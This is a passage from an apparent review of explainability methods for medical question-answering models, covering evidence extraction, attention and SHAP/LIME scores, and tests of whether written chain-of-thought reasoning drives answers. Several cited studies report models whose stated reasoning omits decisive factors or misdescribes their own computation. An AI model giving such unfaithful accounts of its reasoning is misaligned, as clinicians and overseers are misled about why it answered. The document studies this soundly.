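2. Delirium occurred in 24 of 200 patients on melatonin and 44 of 200 on placebo (P = 0.008).
3. Length of stay was similar in the two groups.
4. Melatonin may help to prevent delirium after hip surgery.

The question is whether melatonin reduced delirium, and an expert marks sentence 2 as the evidence. Three models each answer "yes" with a probability of 0.90 and display sentence 2.

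| Model | Without sentence 2 | Sentence 2 alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which uses the results | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| B, which uses the conclusion | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| C, which can use either | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A clinician would see the same answer and the same passage from each model, and the passage exactly matches the expert's choice. But model B scores badly on both measures because its answer came from the authors' conclusion and hardly depended on the numbers, which matters when authors overstate their results. A developer needs both measures because comprehensiveness alone doesn't distinguish model B from model C, which scores just as poorly on it only because the abstract gives the finding twice.

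ERASER's results on Evidence Inference include a case similar to model B. The words with the highest attention weights agreed with the doctors' passages far better than random words did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), yet removing them barely changed the model's confidence (comprehensiveness of −0.002). The model was weak, with a macro-F1 of 0.429, so the result may not hold for better models. Another method had a sufficiency of −0.138, meaning the model was more confident when given a few fragments than when given the whole article. Deletion produces texts unlike those a model was trained on, which may account for part of any change in confidence.

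DeYoung, Jain and colleagues did not apply these measures to select-first systems, which they regarded as inherently faithful. Given Jacovi and Goldberg's objections, that view seems too generous.

### Finding the evidence in trial reports

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) built the original Evidence Inference dataset, described in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, by hiring doctors to write roughly 10,000 questions on 2,419 articles and mark the passages that answered them. The best model scored 0.520. A model that received the doctors' passages scored 0.739, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right few lines among some 4,200 words. A year later, a two-stage system by DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues scored 0.780, or 0.851 with the doctors' passages. In the articles they added, 63% of the marked passages were outside the abstract, so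 a system that searches only abstracts can't display them.

Models have since become much better at answering questions than at finding the passages that support the answers. In *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 260 of the questions. The models answered 90% to 92% correctly, but the evidence they selected overlapped with the doctors' by 62% to 67% (measured by F1 score, which is lowered by both extra and missing text). With GPT-5.5, changing the examples in the prompt raised the overlap from 43.5% to 62.2%, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. Some of the mismatch is probably harmless, since a report may state its main finding in several places and the doctors did not always mark them all.

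A developer might therefore drop the passage. The small model in Li's *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) scores 0.925 and gives a probability with each answer but no passage. Among the 80% of answers in which it was most confident, only 2.6% were wrong. The probabilities are very useful for deciding which answers to check, but they don't help a reader check them. When Li swapped the treatment and the comparator, "increased" should have become "decreased", but the model reversed only 67% of such answers. A reader who could see the relevant sentence could catch that mistake in seconds.

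BioASQ also has a separate task in which systems return snippets from articles, and the organisers compare these with snippets chosen by biomedical experts. Many papers report only accuracy on BioASQ's yes/no questions, which does not measure the quality of the snippets.

### Copying sentences from a patient's record

ArchEHR-QA applies the same idea to hospital records. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course of Hospitalization*, matched questions from health forums to de-identified records. Clinicians marked which sentences in each record were essential to the answer. Systems must answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences they use.

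*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a competition entry in which a language model flags the relevant sentences, then drafts a template for the answer, and the software inserts the flagged sentences verbatim. The system scored 42.0% overall, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' baseline. The overall score averages how well the system cited the right sentences (52.1%) and how closely its answer resembled a clinician's (31.9%). The system found 57% of the essential sentences, but only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential. The baseline found 22%, though 72% of its citations were essential. A clinician in a hurry might prefer the baseline's shorter list, but would risk missing something essential.

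Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can introduce errors when it writes the template, and that the 75-word cap often forced the system to rewrite the sentences it had copied. Their own example illustrates the first problem. The template introduces the reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured aorta, but one of the three sentences beneath it is about the wound healing well. That sentence is taken word for word from the record, but it isn't a reason for the operation.

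Other teams used the first two designs. Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025), in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, selected sentences first and concluded that accurate selection was critical to answer quality. Arvan and colleagues' answer-first system came third at finding evidence in the 2026 edition, with an F1 of 62.9%. These scores measure agreement with clinicians, so they can't show which design is more faithful.

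### Explicit rationales, and four examples

In *Reason and Verify*, Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026) use "rationale" more loosely, to mean written reasoning that cites retrieved passages. Their system fetches 20 PubMed abstracts by keyword, and a model keeps the best five. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, then writes the reasoning and the answer, and GPT-4o checks each statement against the abstracts.

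With three worked examples in the prompt, the system answered 89.1% of BioASQ yes/no questions and 66.5% of PubMedQA questions correctly. It reached 73.0% on PubMedQA in a different configuration. In the simplest comparison, asking for a rationale raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.8% on BioASQ and from 70.0% to 73.0% on PubMedQA. The PubMedQA gain amounts to 15 questions out of 500, and Khan and colleagues did no significance tests.

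These scores also don't show that the answers came from the passages, because the model is prompted to answer from its own knowledge if the documents are not useful. The "faithfulness" score counts a statement as correct if its conclusion is right, even when the cited documents don't support it, so a high score doesn't establish either faithfulness or support as defined here.

The expert study was a pilot in which two people experienced in language technology, not clinicians, rated how well the reasoning matched the documents in four examples. Their average scores were 0.85 and 0.65, while GPT-4o's was 0.94. On one example they gave 0.75 and 0.30, and GPT-4o gave 0.93. Four examples are too few to estimate quality, as Khan and colleagues say, but the gap between the scores is a reason to be wary of the automatic checker until someone runs a larger study.

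### What a passage leaves out

A good passage lets a clinician compare the answer with the original wording. In the melatonin example, she can see that the outcome was delirium, the comparison was with placebo, and the rates were 12% and 22%. She could also easily spot a paraphrase that turned "may help to prevent" into "prevents".

A clinician who sees only the extracted passage can't tell what the rest of the article reports. Lehman and colleagues mention a trial in which infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with placebo, but significantly increased the use of painkillers. A sentence reporting either result would correctly support an answer about that outcome, but it would mislead a clinician who relied on it alone to decide about the drug. Such mixed results are common, and 67% of the articles in their dataset had questions with different answers.

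A passage from one study also can't show what several studies find together. Suppose that three trials each report an event in 12 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 controls. Each has a P value of about 0.12, so each article reports no significant difference, and a system could quote any of them faithfully. The pooled figures are 36 of 300 and 60 of 300, with a P value of about 0.008. None of the three articles contains this combined result, which the clinician needs, so it would have to come from a systematic review or from a calculation that the system explains.

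Finally, the passage describes the patients in the trial, who may differ from the clinician's patient. If the melatonin trial excluded people with dementia, that fact would probably be in the methods section, far from the sentence with the result. A clinician treating a man with dementia could check the quoted numbers, find them correct and still not know that the trial excluded patients like him. Showing the exclusion criteria beside the result would help, though reading them would take up more of her three minutes.

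## Reading attention weights and other word-importance scores

A clinician can read an extracted passage as ordinary text. Word-importance scores give finer detail, but the clinician has to know what each number means. Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain because the model calculates them anyway.

### How attention works

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in which one word's vector takes in information from the others. The model computes a query for the word it is updating, and a key and a value for every word it can draw on. It compares the query with each key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in proportion to the weights:

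αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ / √d)

output = Σₜ αₜvₜ

Here q is the query, kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of word t, αₜ is the attention weight on that word, and d is the length of the query. Dividing by √d stops the comparisons from growing with the length of the vectors.

Suppose a model is asked whether a patient on warfarin can take an antibiotic for a bladder infection. To keep the example small, let d be 4, use only three words, and let each value be a single number representing support for "yes, prescribe".

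| Word | q·k | q·k / √d | Weight α | Value v | Contribution αv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| infection | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| bladder | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

"Infection" supplies about four-fifths of the output because its value is so much larger, but a heat map of the weights would make "warfarin" the darkest word. A physician looking at the map might reasonably think that the system had considered the interaction. Something similar may happen in real systems. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) found that medical image models could give a right and a wrong answer with very similar attention maps, so the researchers looked for the difference in the values.

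### From weights to a heat map

A model produces many sets of attention weights for each word it writes, so there is no single set to display. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out the calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,024 sets of weights per word, or more than 50,000 for a 50-word answer.

Developers have to reduce these weights to one number per word. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) built a tool that sorts medical articles by study design and shades the words of each abstract. They took the weights from the final layer and averaged them across the heads. This is a common choice, but averaging can hide a high weight in a single head. If one head out of 32 puts a weight of 0.9 on "warfarin" and the others give it almost none, the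 average is about 0.03, even if that head determined the answer. By the final layer, the vector in the position of "warfarin" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on that position isn't necessarily a high weight on the drug. A developer who chose another layer could highlight different words for the same answer from the same model.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

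The best-known dispute concerns older and simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly tested models with a single layer of attention on top of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. The tasks included sorting film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles. They argue from two premises about what would be true if attention weights explained a prediction.

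One premise is that attention weights should rank words in much the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients (explained below) and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between attention and gradients was 0.38 to 0.47 on the diabetes summaries and only 0.20 on the news questions. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace grant that neither alternative is ground truth, and that noise from the many irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

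The other premise is that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random, and the output often hardly changed. They then searched for the most different weights that would keep the output almost the same. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones "was", yet the model classified the review as negative with equal confidence. A heat map of the new weights would have suggested a different and implausible explanation for the same prediction. The diabetes task was a partial exception. When a summary contained evidence of diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

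Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiment with altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights for one text at a time, so they had not shown that any working model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different weights. They succeeded on several tasks, though their weights did not diverge as far from the originals as those Jain and Wallace had found.

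They also tested whether the original weights contained useful information by giving them to a much simpler model that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes summaries, this model reached an F1 score of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with alternative weights from a model trained to differ, and 0.40 with equal weights, so the original weights picked out informative words. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well.

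Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to Jain and Wallace's assumption that a prediction has one correct explanation, or a few very similar ones. A text can contain more than one sufficient reason for an answer, as when an abstract reports its main finding twice. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as *an* explanation, and think a reader who only wants a plausible one has no reason to demand that it be unique.

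Jain and Wallace's warning holds for a clinician who wants to know what drove an answer. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the alternative weights are a reason for caution about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Their reply shows that trained weights aren't arbitrary and that finding an alternative set doesn't make the original meaningless, but a developer still has to test the model in question.

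Neither paper tested transformers, and there is less evidence on question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train question-answering models with different attention weights and failed, which may mean that attention is harder to manipulate in those tasks or just that the method didn't work. The ablation result on trial reports is more direct evidence against reading the weights as an explanation, because removing the most attended words barely affected the model's confidence.

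### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Gradient methods estimate how sensitive an answer's score y is to each word by calculating how fast y would change with each number in the word's vector. A simple version, Input × Gradient, multiplies each number by the corresponding rate and adds up the results: Rᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂y/∂xᵢₖ. This takes little computation, but it only describes the effect of very small changes. If the model is already almost certain, a decisive word can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by moving in small steps from a neutral input, such as blank text, to the real one and accumulating the gradients along the way. Its scores depend on which neutral input the developer picked.

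LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily. Each word's score is its coefficient in that sum. The scores therefore describe the sum, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses the need to check how closely it matches the model. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) describes further problems with clinical notes: a second run may give different scores, deletions leave broken sentences, and separate scores for "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" can miss the importance of the whole term.

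SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one, in every possible order. A word's score is the average change in the output when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over every set of the other words, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty text. A question of 21 words has over a million such sets for each word, so the software usually samples them. The common version, Kernel SHAP, is closely related to LIME. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) notes that LIME gives exact Shapley values if it weights the altered texts in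 a particular way.

### When the methods disagree

Two methods can rank the same words differently without either being wrong. Suppose a model estimates a patient's bleeding risk from a note containing "warfarin", "anticoagulated" and "elderly". Without these words, its output is 0.10. Either "warfarin" or "anticoagulated" adds 0.70, but both together add no more than one alone. "Elderly" adds 0.10, so the full note scores 0.90.

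| Word | Leave-one-out | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 0 | 0.35 |
| anticoagulated | 0 | 0.35 |
| elderly | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out ranks "elderly" first because the other two words are synonyms, and deleting one leaves the other to support the same answer. SHAP splits the credit between the synonyms and ranks "elderly" last. A doctor shown only the leave-one-out scores might conclude that the model had not used the mention of the blood thinner.

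SHAP's sharing of credit among words isn't always an advantage. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested the methods on triage cases with planted warning signs. About 55% of the top leave-one-out words fell in the sentences with those signs, compared with about 48% for SHAP and 33% for a random ranking. Most cases had only one or two warning signs, so deleting a key phrase had a direct effect.

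*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of scoring word importance on medical abstracts that a transformer had classified correctly. For each pair of methods, the researchers divided the number of top-20 words the two shared by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The average was 0.27, or roughly eight or nine shared words. All five methods picked "metastatic" in an abstract about melanoma, but no word appeared in all five lists for one about jaw inflammation. The researchers suggest that disagreement could warn of an unreliable prediction, but they compared the methods on only five abstracts, one for each category.

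Rahman and colleagues showed such a disagreement to the intensive-care clinicians they interviewed. Their tool predicts deterioration from vital signs and does not answer questions. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method did. For another patient, both methods included the right sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians mostly took the alert as a reason to review the patient, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. They tolerated conflicting reasons for correct alerts, but this may not carry over to a wrong answer about a drug, where there may be no vital signs to check at the bedside.

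### Looking inside medical models

Recent work also looks for concepts in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained such networks on about 195,000 medical questions and found features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. General-purpose labels can be badly wrong in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart-valve replacements.

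Ahsan and Wallace also found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and to words such as "cocaine". When they artificially increased it in two small models, the share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 and 80 percentage points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race. This is strong evidence of a hidden influence, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the effect. Suppressing the feature reduced bias in simple tasks but was less successful in realistic ones.

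*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) found features for broad disease categories in all 11 open models tested. Strengthening the relevant features gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in one family of models. But finding a concept in a model doesn't guarantee that the model acts on it. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier could identify hazardous triage cases from a model's activations, but intervening on those activations only partly corrected the model's behaviour. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) mapped the layers in which five models process symptoms, diseases and drugs. These maps may help developers, but they don't explain any single answer.

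Heat maps on medical images have done poorly in recent tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that one chest X-ray model placed only 3.7% of its attention inside the boxes that marked the true findings, less than it placed in random boxes. Attention has done better for tracing text. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) found that statements in clinical summaries were more often true to the source when attention had traced them to the right part of it.

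Researchers have tested few of these methods with clinicians. In a blinded evaluation by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, stronger features predicted which answers clinicians preferred, but this did not test the features as explanations. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians chose which of two heat maps looked more reasonable and trustworthy, which measures plausibility. Carvallo and colleagues had five medical experts classify 200 articles each. On average, the experts rated the helpfulness of highlighted words between about 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5 in the reported comparisons, and that of the model's stated probability above 4. They preferred shading to more precise bars under the words. The ratings don't show whether the highlighting or the probability made their classifications more accurate.

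### What a highlight leaves unexplained

Highlights suit some tasks, such as debugging a model, better than others. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues tested a model that classified a safety study of lung biopsies under cancer, and SHAP attributed most of that prediction to the word "biopsy". A developer can act on that, for example by testing the model on other abstracts that mention biopsies but not cancer.

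The physician asking about warfarin needs to know whether the answer is true, and word-importance scores can't show her that. If the scores are faithful, dark shading on "warfarin" and the antibiotic's name shows that the answer was sensitive to those words, but the shading could be the same whether the answer was that the combination is safe or that it is dangerous. It also doesn't show how the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect or how likely the patient is to bleed. If the model learned about the interaction in training, the question contains no sentence about it to highlight. She would still have to look up the interaction to check the answer.

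## Written reasoning and how to test whether it drove the answer

The physician can learn from written reasoning how the antibiotic affects warfarin, which word-importance scores can't show. A language model can write that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and that another antibiotic would be safer, and she can check both statements in a pharmacology reference. But she can't tell from the text whether the model would have given the same answer without that reasoning. This matters if she takes good reasoning about one patient as a sign that the model will handle the next patient well.

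### How a model produces its reasoning

If q is the question, r the written reasoning and y the answer, the probability that a model produces both texts is

P(r, y | q) = P(r | q) × P(y | q, r)

The model first writes the reasoning r, then writes the answer y with both the question and r as input. The answer may depend on what the reasoning says, or it may depend directly on the question, in which case the model would have given the same answer after almost any reasoning. The text looks the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it which one occurred.

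The simplest way to get written reasoning is to tell the model to think step by step, or to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Extra training leads reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write a long text, the reasoning trace, before a shorter response to the user. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that the leading American companies withhold the full trace. Clinicians therefore usually see only the response. Some systems answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

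Models often answer more accurately when they write out their steps, because each intermediate result becomes input for the next step. In a long dose calculation, the final answer may well depend on the written steps. This is less clear when a model recognises a disease from a familiar description.

### Why the text need not report the computation

A model runs through all its layers before it writes each word, and the reader sees only the word. Training rewards likely text and correct answers, and a model can produce both without describing what happened in its layers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of written reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation. In one, Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with stored patterns, such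 as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the stored patterns.

In another example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 and 12. It incorrectly writes that the third side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment. Following the written steps would give 33 instead of 30, so the model must have done part of the calculation without writing it down.

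Barez and colleagues ask that the steps in an explanation matter to the answer and that the explanation leave out no important cause. They don't require it to report every internal operation. By their count, 14 of 35 recent medical papers that used written reasoning relied on it as an account of how the model worked. The count is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did drive it. Decorative reasoning can still be useful to a reader who checks what it says.

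Readers' ratings don't reveal any of this. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers to 30 patients' questions. They flagged unacknowledged corrections like the one in the triangle example in at most 3.3% of their ratings for any model, but they could flag only what was visible in the text. Automatic scores can also blur the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) combines the two into one trust score. One explanation, about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors into young recipients, got 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. These combine to 0.61, which doesn't show that faithfulness was the problem.

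### Removing the findings that the reasoning cites

Researchers can test a cited finding by deleting it from the question. Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 MedQA questions and three commercial models from 2025:

1. The model answers the question in at most five reasoning steps, and supports each step with an exact quotation from the question.
2. The researchers replace one quotation with the word "REDACTED" and put the question to the model again.
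3. They restore the quotation, remove the next one, and repeat until they have tested every step.

A step counts as causal if its removal changes the answer. The main score, causal density, is the share of causal steps in each question, averaged over all N questions:

causal density = (1/N) Σᵢ (causal steps in question i / all steps in question i)

Two further scores separate good changes from bad ones. The damage rate is the average share of removals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the rescue rate is the average share that turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

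| Model | Correct at first | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Removing a reasoning step left the answer unchanged about nine times in ten. Accuracy fell for all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They base this on rescue rates being higher than damage rates, but the rescue rate is a share of the wrong answers and the damage rate is a share of the right ones, which were far more numerous. For ChatGPT-5, a rescue rate of 0.31 on eight wrong answers means about 2.5 questions gained, while a damage rate of 0.05 on 92 right answers means 4.6 lost. The rescue rates are also very imprecise because they are based on only eight,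 14 and 11 wrong answers, some of which might have changed if the researchers had simply asked again.

The method also lets the model write new reasoning each time, so it tests whether the answer depended on a finding in the question but provides little evidence of whether the written step itself had any effect.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, most of them open, with 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed the mentions of each concept in turn. Their causal faithfulness score for a question is

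CFS = concepts whose removal changes the answer / concepts cited

The overall average was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts passed the test. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax to 0.33 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

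Their own worked example raises doubts about the measurement. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother took lithium and drank alcohol. GPT-4o-mini chose "Low PTH" (a low level of parathyroid hormone) as the likely finding, and cited five concepts:

| Cited concept | In the case as printed? | Scored as causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes | No |
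| Cardiac anomalies | Yes | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | No | Yes |

The model inferred the diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, and hypoparathyroidism nearly restates its answer. The case mentions neither, so the researchers could not have deleted them. If the answer changed anyway, the researchers probably altered something else, such as the answer option, or the model gave a different answer by chance. The example scores 3 out of 5, or 0.60, but would score 1 out of 3 if only the concepts that appear in the case were counted.

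Random variation between runs could greatly affect the score. If a model picks option A on 90% of runs and option B on the other 10%, two runs on the same question will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so the model would score 0.18 on average even if nothing were removed. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, answer consistency averaged between 73% and 96%, depending on the model. If answers varied as much in the removal test, a good part of the 0.233 could be noise. Researchers can easily correct for this by asking the model the unedited question again and subtracting the changes that occur anyway, but neither team reports doing so.

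### Two sufficient findings

Noise makes these scores too high, but they can also be far too low when a question gives the same information twice. One question in Afolabi and colleagues' study describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers removed the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the boy's several hospital stays for bacterial infections were still mentioned in the next sentence, so a model could still use that information.

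The problem remains even if researchers delete every mention, because different findings can point to the same disease. Suppose the silver hair and the blood smear are each enough for model A to make the diagnosis. Model B was trained on the question and recognises it from other details. Both models cite the hair and the smear. The invented figures below are the probabilities they give to Chediak-Higashi syndrome.

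| Findings left in the question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hair and smear | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hair only | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Smear only | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Removing either finding alone changes neither model's answer, so both explanations score 0 out of 2, even though only model A's is faithful. The difference appears only when the researchers remove both findings together. To test five cited findings fully, they would have to try all 31 combinations instead of five single removals. Both teams list removing several items at once as future work.

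This is a serious weakness in medicine. A well-founded diagnosis usually rests on several findings that agree, so an explanation is likely to score lower when the evidence for the answer is stronger.

Confidence has a similar effect. Suppose a model is choosing between two diagnoses, and one finding multiplies the odds in favour of the first by seven. If the odds with the finding are 140 to 1, removing it leaves them at 20 to 1 and the answer stays the same. If they are 3 to 1, removing it brings them to 3 to 7 and the answer changes. The finding has the same influence on the odds in both cases, but it counts as decorative in the first case and causal in the second because only the second answer changes.

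Models are usually more confident when they are right, so this alone could make correct answers score lower. It would also explain two other results in the study. Scores tended to be lower when a model answered a question more consistently (a correlation of −0.466), and they rose with difficulty. MiniMax, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Random variation between runs would produce the same pattern. Bolla and colleagues may still be right about shortcuts, and they acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score. But their results don't distinguish a shortcut from a well-supported answer, or show that models invented three-quarters of their reasons after the fact. The safer conclusion is that clinicians shouldn't assume the answer would change if one of the cited findings were absent.

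### Comparing a finding's influence with how often the model mentions it

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure how much each finding matters instead of recording only whether the answer flips. They tested three models on 30 MedQA questions about patients. GPT-4o first lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question without each one. The model under test then answers every version 50 times. The measured effect of a concept is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

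effect = Σ_y P(y | question without the concept) × ln [ P(y | question without the concept) / P(y | question) ]

Here y runs over the answer options. If removing a concept changes a model's probabilities for two options from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities don't change, the effect is zero.

The researchers compare this with the implied effect, which is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the model most often mentions the concepts that matter most, and negative if it tends to mention the ones that matter least. Because the concepts are compared within the same question, a confident answer isn't scored lower just because it is hard to change. Using 50 answers also reduces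 the effect of chance, and a statistical model that pools similar concepts across questions reduces it further.

Their clearest case is a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and later meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

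| Concept | Measured effect | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status affected the answer more than any other concept, but the model's explanation left it out. A psychiatrist reading the explanation would probably check the blood pressure and the refusal of food, and have no reason to ask how much the answer depended on her being alert. Redundancy could account for the small effects of the concepts that the explanation included, but not for this omission, because removing mental status alone had a large effect. Overall faithfulness on this question was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so the score is less well established than the omission.

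Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals overlap widely, so these scores are weak evidence for ranking the models. The method also relies on GPT-4o to rewrite the cases and judge which concepts an explanation presents as influential, and Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes.

### Editing the reasoning itself

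The tests so far change the question, but to find out whether the written reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning. Xu and colleagues took reasoning that 14 models had written for questions from four medical benchmarks, removed the final answer, and edited what remained. They cut off the second half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped two steps. The model then continued from the edited text and gave an answer.

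The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4o got about 85% right with or without the edits. When nine open models answered the questions without writing any reasoning, their accuracy rose by a median of only 0.4 percentage points. For these models and questions, most answers evidently didn't require written reasoning.

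This is limited evidence about any single answer. The model still has the question during the edited run, so it can recover from a damaged step, as a clinician would want. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. Most of the open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and answered multiple-choice questions for which recognition may be enough. Reasoning may matter more in longer problems.

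Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, for instance by turning "mild" into "severe" or "reports fever" into "does not report fever". They recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. In one example, they replaced acute with chronic mountain sickness in a question about prevention. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits across 11 open models, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

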